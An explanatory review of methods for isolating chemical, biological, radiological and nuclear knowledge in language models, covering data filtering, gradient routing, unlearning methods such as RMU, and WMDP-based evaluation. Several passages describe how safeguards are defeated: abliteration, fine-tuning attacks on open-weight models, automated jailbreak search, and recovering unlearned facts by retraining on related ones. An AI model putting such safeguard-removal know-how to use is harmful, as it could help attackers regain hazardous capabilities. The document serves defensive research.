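# Isolating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge in language models

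## Why developers try to keep this knowledge out of models

Making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons takes specialised knowledge. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn some of that knowledge from their training text. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A smaller line of research targets the knowledge itself. Researchers delete hazardous text before training, remove the knowledge from a finished model, or steer it into a part of the model that they can later remove or switch off. Isolation is the general term for these methods.

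Most of this knowledge is dual use, meaning that the same facts serve good ends and bad ones. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. So a method has to remove the forget domain (the knowledge the developer wants gone) without degrading the retain domain (the knowledge the developer wants to keep). Researchers call the overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge entanglement. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about joint research with the firm AE Studio, Anthropic concedes that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

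### How the knowledge gets in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random and that training then adjusts.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that really follows, and computes the loss, a measure of prediction error. For a single token,

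loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then works out which way to move each weight so that the loss shrinks (the gradient), moves all of them slightly, and goes on to the next batch of text. One such round is a step. Nobody sets out to teach the model virology. But a virology paper is full of sentences that are hard to finish without knowing some virology, and a model that gets better at finishing them has picked some up along the way.

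In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens were a separate phase, called annealing, with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. They built the models for research and did not try to match the best models of the same size.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a list of numbers passes through the stack, and each layer adds to those numbers. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens. Each head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those that score high. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a large matrix of weights, applies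 a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are called neurons, and some methods for isolating knowledge reserve particular neurons for particular subjects. Ordinary training doesn't do this. It spreads what the model learns about viruses, like everything else, across the whole network, so developers can't remove the model's knowledge of virology afterwards by deleting one part.

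Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common shortcut. It leaves an original weight matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds on top:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) contains about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. A developer can use an adapter to install a safeguard, but anyone who has the weights can train another adapter to undo it.

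### What refusals and classifiers leave in place

Developers currently rely on two safeguards, refusal training and classifiers. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that score the main model's inputs or outputs and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic describes both as guarding against dangerous outputs, but neither changes the knowledge stored in the model.

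Classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model because they sit outside it. Refusal training does alter the weights, but the change seems to be shallow. Jain and colleagues (2023), cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact, and that a little more training can bring them back. Refusal training is therefore a form of suppression, where the weights hold the knowledge but the model does not show it, rather than removal, where the weights no longer hold it.

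Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted people and organisations, are the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They differ in how much their safeguards let through. The weights behind Fable 5.1 therefore have all the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1.

Safety classifiers also miss harmful prompts and block benign ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two openly available general-purpose classifiers on biosecurity prompts. ShieldGemma-9B caught 50.9 per cent, while Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 84.5 per cent but also blocked 11.3 per cent of benign requests. A classifier built for biology did better, flagging 97.8 per cent of multi-turn attacks by the third turn, but its detection rate was 80 per cent when the testers removed telltale keywords. Refusal training also varies widely between developers. SecureBio's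 *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose behaviour differed by more than 90 percentage points on prompts that a public model should decline.

Wrongly blocked requests often come from the biologists developers most want to help. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A better classifier would ease the trade-off between preventing misuse and helping biologists, but the model would still hold the dangerous knowledge.

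### Two kinds of attacker

How much that matters depends on what the attacker can get at.

In one threat model (a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker can only send prompts to a model hosted on the developer's computers. The developer can watch how each customer uses the model, and can change it, limit it or take it offline at any time (CTC Sentinel, 2026). The attacker has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals and the classifiers, while under observation. When people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the company running the model itself.

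The other threat model is a person who has downloaded the weights and can retrain them. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. (A thief who stole the weights of a hosted model would be in much the same position.) Classifiers don't stop this person, who can run the model without them, and refusals offer little protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three options: fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or reversing the earlier safety training. Removing a model's capacity to refuse is called "abliteration".

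In 2026 a team led by Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at the American think tank RAND, tried removing the safeguards from several open-weight models. Guerra said in a RAND interview that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier (the most advanced) models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. In a wider test, the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tampered with 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could get around the protections of every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

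Developers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that they take a lot of effort to undo even for someone who can change the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found that further training could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps, often fewer. Guerra doubts that anyone will ever fully achieve tamper resistance.

The difference between the attackers also affects how to test a model. Most evaluators look for prompts that elicit harmful behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that this search gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that it cannot fully capture the realistic risks of an open-weight model. They propose testing with attacks that alter the weights or the model's internal activity. These attacks are a harder test of isolation, and the most important one. If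 the weights lack the knowledge, a jailbreak cannot elicit it, and a person with a downloaded copy has to restore it by training.

### Why the matter is pressing now

In 2025, developers were still unsure how much their models could help people make CBRN weapons. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain or make such weapons, and that OpenAI, as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

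By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped hedging about the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at this threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

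The margin below CB-2 may be thin. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but outside testers have also found strong results. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0 per cent on a test of practical virology, better than every human expert who had taken it, and SecureBio, which ran the test, observed no refusals. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains have concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think bear on real-world risk.

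Test scores are only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon, and nobody can run the full experiment because it would require someone to build one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on how large the risk is. Guerra, quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), thinks that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". The best reason for calm was a 2025 laboratory study in which language models did not help novices much, but that reason has weakened. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

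Open-weight models make this more urgent. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that they lag closed models by six to twelve months. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that by August 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks its testers set. If lags stay about this short, anyone will probably soon be able to download models with capabilities that Anthropic now keeps behind classifiers. Few developers of open-weight models check for this problem adequately. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that one met all the standards they propose and most met none.

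Isolation is only a partial defence. As Guerra says, getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and the attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence, only three of which are controls on information and AI tools. Such controls might stop a lone individual but are unlikely to slow a state with a weapons programme.

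### Where a method can act

Researchers list the available methods in different ways. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper about testing AI agents on biology tasks, lists the removal of training data, unlearning and post-training measures alongside the screening of DNA orders. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes restrictions on access from changes to pretraining. The simplest way to tell the methods apart is by where each one acts.

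- On the data: data filtering deletes hazardous text, by the document or by the token, before the model learns from it.
- On the learning process: gradient routing controls which weights may learn from which text, so that hazardous knowledge gathers in weights that the developer can later set to zero, a step called ablation.
- On the finished weights: unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge.
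- On access at use: the developer keeps the knowledge available, sometimes in a separate module, and switches it on only for approved users.

Controlling access when a model is used works only while the developer holds the weights, so it can't protect a model whose weights are already public unless the developer removed the hazardous part before release. The other methods can in principle protect both public and privately held models, and developers can combine them. Anthropic, for example, has experimented with both filtering and routing.

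Unlearning and refusal training both change the weights of a finished model, but unlearning aims to make the model unable to answer, rather than just unwilling. It is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has succeeded, because a model that cannot answer a question and one that merely does not answer can produce identical text. Researchers mostly test for the difference using harmless stand-ins for the real knowledge, especially a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

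## How researchers measure whether knowledge has been removed

### What WMDP tests

A public test of real weapons knowledge would give some of that knowledge away, so researchers ask models about harmless material closely related to it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the multiple-choice test that much of this research relies on. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The first release had 4,157 questions. The conference version has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

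The biology part follows the steps someone would take to develop a biological weapon. Its topics include dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses), research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and viral vectors used in gene therapy. The chemistry part runs from obtaining materials through synthesis and purification to deployment, and includes explosives. The cybersecurity part covers the stages of a cyberattack and falls outside CBRN.

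Li and colleagues chose questions on topics that lead to, are closely related to, or form part of hazardous knowledge. Research on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to developing new ones, so they expected a model that lost its knowledge of enhancement to lose much of its knowledge of developing new pathogens too. Experts flagged sensitive questions for deletion, and outside lawyers helped check the rest against American export controls. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

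To test whether harmless knowledge tracks the dangerous kind, Li and colleagues gave two models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Before and after unlearning, both models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence for the proxy, but it covers only biology, two models and one unlearning method. A narrower method, which removed little beyond the facts in the public questions, could lower the public score and leave the dangerous knowledge intact.

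Recent models do well on the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models, which range from 78.1 to 86.4 per cent on biology and from 64.6 to 76.5 per cent on chemistry. A method that erased such a model's biology knowledge would have to lower its biology score by more than 50 points. The models in isolation experiments usually start with much lower scores.

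### High scores without the knowledge

Models can answer some of the biology questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues, who used the questions to test their filtered models, found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. They also showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, about twice the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

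All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868 as a shortcut-resistant subset. This probably excludes some fair questions too, because a model with virology knowledge can sometimes identify the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The testing program presents the question four times, each time with a different answer after it, and computes for each answer

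score = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to those tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* stops long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. Some questions make no sense without the options in view ("Which of the following is the most…?"), and leaving out 197 of these gave a set of 1,076.

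Every model they tried did worse on the harder versions:

| Model | All biology questions | Shortcut-resistant subset | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The choice of test version can change whether a method appears to work. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on their most strictly filtered data scored 39.9 per cent on all the questions, 34.7 per cent on the shortcut-resistant subset and roughly chance on the fill-in version. The filter appears to have left a fair amount of biology knowledge in the model if judged by the first score, but almost none if judged by the last. I would not take the fill-in result as the true one, though, because a model with partial knowledge can often rule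 out wrong options when it sees them together, and the fill-in version gives no credit for that.

A low score can also mislead. Filtering might remove many of the multiple-choice questions from the training data, and the model would then do badly for lack of practice. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 extra multiple-choice documents that they had first screened with their biology filter. Both models gained about 2 points on the shortcut-resistant subset, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so lack of practice did not explain it.

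Researchers also need to test the retain domain, usually with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The loss they find depends on which subjects they count. O'Brien and colleagues reported one score for the 53 subjects outside biology and another for high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genomics out of both because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. That's a reasonable choice when the aim is to remove the overlapping material, but neither score measures how much the filtering would reduce the model's usefulness to a virologist.

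### Putting a number on what is left

Since guessing earns 25 per cent, researchers often subtract it before comparing two models. The share of its above-chance performance that a model keeps is

(accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used this measure when they filtered CBRN text out of the training data of an Anthropic model. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, so the share kept was

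(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

and they reported a reduction of 33 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the drop was only 2.9 points, in a model that knew little to begin with. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points. Taking both margins at their extremes, the reduction could be anything from about 25 to about 41 per cent. And a model that started at 80 per cent would, after the same proportional loss, still score about 62. A relative reduction means little unless the two accuracies stand next to it.

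Very small models can't give meaningful results on WMDP, so researchers instead measure their loss on text from the domain they are meant to forget. Raw loss is hard to interpret because it falls ever more slowly as training goes on. If loss shrank in proportion to *s*^(−0.1), where *s* is the number of training steps, doubling the training would cut it by only 7 per cent. A small difference in loss can therefore reflect a twofold difference in training.

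Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get round this by converting loss into training time. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each kind of text as training proceeds, and fit a curve *L*(*s*) to the results. Read backwards, the curve gives *L*⁻¹(ℓ), the step at which the baseline had a loss of ℓ. The compute ratio of a model *M* on a body of text *D* is then

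CR(*M*, *D*) = *L*⁻¹(loss of *M* on *D*) / *L*⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on *D*)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model without virology has the same loss on virology papers as the baseline had at step 2,000. The model's compute ratio on virology is then 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2. Ideally, the ratio is 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 on everything the model should keep.

In practice no useful model has a compute ratio of 0, because predicting a virology paper takes a good deal of ordinary English and general science. Roland and colleagues tested this kind of overlap with children's stories sorted by topic. A model trained without any stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. It therefore makes sense to compare a removal method with a model trained on filtered data.

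An average loss can also be high because a few tokens have become almost impossible to predict while the rest remain easy. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) checked for this after removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and found that the loss had risen across biology tokens generally. They caution that loss may still not reflect how well a model performs real tasks.

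Shilov and colleagues also introduced leakage, which measures how much a model learns from forget-domain text that nobody has labelled. They needed it to test selective gradient masking, a form of gradient routing. For this experiment they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to isolate, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Separately, they trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out what loss on Spanish each amount produces. One of the masked models had seen 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so

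leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7 per cent

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses just as it would in ordinary training.

The 0.7 per cent leakage figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Spanish should be easier to isolate than virology because it has its own vocabulary and grammar, while virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology. Ablation can also make a model assign extremely low probabilities to the relevant tokens, which raises the loss even if some of the knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results with a small trained adjustment to the model's output scores, but to simplify comparison across model sizes, they left it out when they measured leakage.

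### Telling removal from suppression

None of these measures can establish that the knowledge has left the weights. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that retains virology knowledge but answers virology questions at random scores about 25 per cent, the same as a model that has lost the knowledge. The high loss after ablation is inconclusive for the same reason, since a model could retain the knowledge without using it in its predictions.

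Researchers can look inside the model for knowledge that remains. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the numbers passing through a layer, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. On the unlearned models the probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that their method had done more than hide the information. I think this conclusion is too strong, because a failed probe shows only that a simple classifier can't extract the information, and a few rounds of training might still make it usable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent people from retraining an open model to recover the knowledge.

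Fine-tuning gives better evidence, because restoring knowledge is usually quicker than teaching it. The researcher trains the treated model on forget-domain text, tests it at intervals, and does the same with a model that never had the knowledge, usually one trained on filtered data. If the treated model recovers much faster than the other model learns, its weights had kept some of that knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' version of this test, an unlearned model regained its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens, while models trained on filtered data needed at least 85 million.

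Recovery after fine-tuning proves very little by itself, since any capable model will learn virology from enough virology papers. Researchers also need to establish whether the fine-tuning text could have taught the model what it now knows. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology, as well as on relevant text. If WMDP scores rise sharply after training on such unrelated articles, the knowledge was almost certainly in the weights already. A researcher can also divide the forget domain into separate facts, train on some and test on the others. If the model recovers the untrained facts too, the training text can't have supplied them, provided that they can't be inferred from the trained ones.

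The size of these tests varies enormously. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep whichever version of the model reaches the lowest loss. They mean this to represent an attacker with limited resources, and they expect partial recovery with a larger budget, even from filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In the ten earlier papers they compare with their own, the longest runs ranged from 8 steps to 3,000. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is therefore impossible to judge without some details:

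- The data: what the text was, how many distinct examples it contained, and whether the attacker mixed in harmless material. Shilov and colleagues used equal parts of forget-domain and retain-domain text, while O'Brien and colleagues tried a mixture and found that it did not strengthen the attack.
- The number of steps, together with the size of each. A step in O'Brien and colleagues' attack covers 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. A step in Shilov and colleagues' attack covers 260,000 tokens of forget-domain text alone, so 350 of their steps get through as much of it as roughly 2,800 of the others.
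- The total number of tokens, and how often the model saw each one. The 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack come from going through the same documents twice.
- Whether the facts in the test also appear in the training text.

Li and colleagues drew on the same papers to write WMDP's biology questions and to build the biology text that people use for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on that text in their attack. This is a demanding test because the model trains on the sources of the questions, and a model that still scores badly afterwards has passed it. But if the score rises, the model may have learned the answers during the attack.

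### What the tests leave out

A multiple-choice test such as WMDP can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real assistance with biological weapons may also require a model to interpret images and use software tools, which WMDP doesn't cover. The person it is helping also needs practical skill. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether language models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory work. Novices with access to the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole workflow than those without, though there were signs of a modest benefit on some individual tasks.

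The trial tested whether access to a model helps novices, but the case for isolation depends on whether novices do worse with a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge than with one that has it. None of the isolation experiments described here included human participants, so it remains an assumption that a model with a lower WMDP score would give a would-be attacker less help. The assumption is plausible, at least for attackers who depend on the model for facts.

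Biology gets most of the attention among the CBRN domains. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions but did not try to remove chemistry knowledge from models, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. Their chemistry test has only 408 questions, so its results are imprecise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of 4.2 to 4.6 points for chemistry, which are larger than the whole drop that Chen and colleagues measured.

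Chen and colleagues aimed their filter at all four domains, but they measured its effect on hazardous knowledge with WMDP, which has no nuclear or radiological section. Roland and colleagues included nuclear physics, using papers from the US Department of Energy's research repository and elsewhere. They measured loss on those papers, but a model can get worse at predicting nuclear physics papers in general without losing the particular facts that matter for a weapon. None of these studies tests knowledge of radiological weapons.

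## Removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer does not have to sort the whole training set and train on it again. It requires a sample of hazardous text, a sample of harmless text and a short fine-tuning run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed a capability almost completely using labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

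The simplest approach is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on all text, while a method called gradient difference lowers it on the retain domain and raises it on the forget domain:

loss = −(loss on forget text) + (loss on retain text)

The loss on a token, −ln *p*, has no upper limit. Training can always raise it further by pushing *p* closer to zero, and the changes can also affect knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Later methods therefore give the model a definite target on hazardous text.

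### How RMU works

The best known of these methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP and called CUT in the first version of their paper. RMU targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers passed between layers, rather than its final predictions.

1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and picks a fairly early layer.
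2. A program draws a random direction **u**, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 rescaled to length 1, and keeps it for the whole run. Multiplying it by a large constant *c* gives the target *c***u**.
3. On hazardous text, training pulls the activations at the chosen layer towards that target. With *h*(*t*) for the activation at token *t*, the forget loss is the average over tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖², the squared distance between the two.
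4. On harmless text, training holds the activations where they were. The retain loss is the average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖², where *h*₀(*t*) is the frozen copy's activation at the same token.
5. Training minimises the sum of the two, (forget loss) + *α* × (retain loss), where a larger *α* protects general ability more. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

The target is the same for every hazardous token, so as the activations approach it, they lose the information that distinguished one virology question from another, leaving little for the later layers to use. Li and colleagues also found that unusually long activations are hard for later layers to process, which is why *c* is large. The method works poorly if *c* is smaller than the activations' normal length.

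For biology, the forget text was the collection of papers used to write the WMDP questions. Training never used the questions themselves. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology papers as possible retain text, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, because similar text retaught the model what it was supposed to lose. They used general Wikipedia articles instead, so the retain loss did not specifically protect knowledge of harmless virology.

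On the open models of 2024 the results were impressive:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three models kept between 11 and 18 per cent of their above-chance biology performance (guessing scores 25 per cent), and none lost more than 2 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. The method most effective on biology left the biology score at 43.8 per cent and lowered the MMLU score by 7 points.

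An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. After RMU, the college biology score held up, but the score in introductory virology, the subject closest to the forget domain, fell sharply. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were concerned about this sort of damage, so the scores above cover only one of the four CBRN domains.

Li and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. It broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end chip. They used only one prompt from each domain. They conceded that RMU, which changes three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", but answered that retraining fell outside their threat model because a company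 that hosts its own model can apply RMU as the last step before deploying it. That is a fair reply for hosted models, but not for open-weight ones.

### Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and MaxEnt

Circuit breaking is similar to RMU but has a different target. Training changes the direction of the model's activations on hazardous text without specifying a new direction. The forget loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training stops pushing them apart once the similarity reaches 0. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The technique came out of work on jailbreaks. It is intended to make a dangerous answer incoherent once the activations start to resemble those of harmful text, even if a prompt gets the model to begin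 answering.

In latent adversarial training, the model practises against an attack on its own activations. At each step, the training program first searches for a small change *δ* to the activations that makes the model misbehave as badly as possible. It then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model behaves well with that change in place:

minimise over *θ* [ maximum of loss(*θ*, *δ*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

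The limit *ε* keeps the change small. Someone typing prompts can alter the activations only indirectly, so training against direct changes can prepare the model for jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. This training takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because each update requires several rounds of search. Developers can add it to an unlearning method, choosing *δ* to bring back the unwanted knowledge. The resulting model withholds the knowledge under more kinds of attack, but this doesn't show that the weights have lost it.

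MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on hazardous text, so that its output carries no information. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from this target. It is zero when the two match, which gives MaxEnt a natural stopping point that gradient difference lacks. An ordinary loss on harmless text preserves the model's other knowledge. Lee and colleagues compared MaxEnt with RMU on small models that had learned arithmetic, trying to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt left the models 80 per cent accurate on the arithmetic they were meant to keep and 1.3 per cent accurate on the arithmetic they were meant to lose. With RMU, the figures were 62 and 6.8 per cent.

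### Recovering facts that the attacker never trained on

All these methods measure success by the model's behavior on hazardous text. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests what the weights still contain by giving an attacker some of the unlearned facts and measuring how many of the others the attacker can recover.

They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the developer had trained the model on that fact and then unlearned it. If the method truly removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with *Y* for the right answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning method, removal means

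*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical substitute.

The developer chooses facts that can't be inferred from one another, splits them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*, and applies unlearning to both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on *T* and tests it on *V*.

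Deeb and Roger did this mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- the years of major twentieth-century events
- MMLU subjects, grouped into ten categories with little in common
- WMDP, after they had taken out questions that relied on the same information
- invented birthdays for invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on the retained questions by no more than 5 per cent. The unlearning used plain prose and the attack used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact however someone asks for it. The attack trained the model on only 628 questions, each seen at most six times, and tested it on 157 others. They repeated the attack at six learning rates (the size of each adjustment to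 the weights) and kept the best result.

Their main measure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after the attack) / (original model's accuracy on *V* after the same attack)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent and guessing alone would score 25, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 52.8. The attack would then have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

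Since the facts in *T* give no clue to those in *V*, the recovered answers must have come from the weights. Deeb and Roger used the birthdays to check that the two groups were independent. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on *V* after training on *T*, not far above guessing. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the facts without removing them. It had probably given the model a general tendency to avoid the right answer on a whole class of questions. Training on some of those questions removed the tendency, so the model could answer the others again.

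An attacker may therefore be able to restore the removed knowledge using facts from the same field that they already know or can look up, without a copy of the dangerous material.

Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent, and the attack still recovered most of the unlearned dates. They also ran the attack on the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and got a similar result. Representation noising, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, failed against a wider search of training settings.

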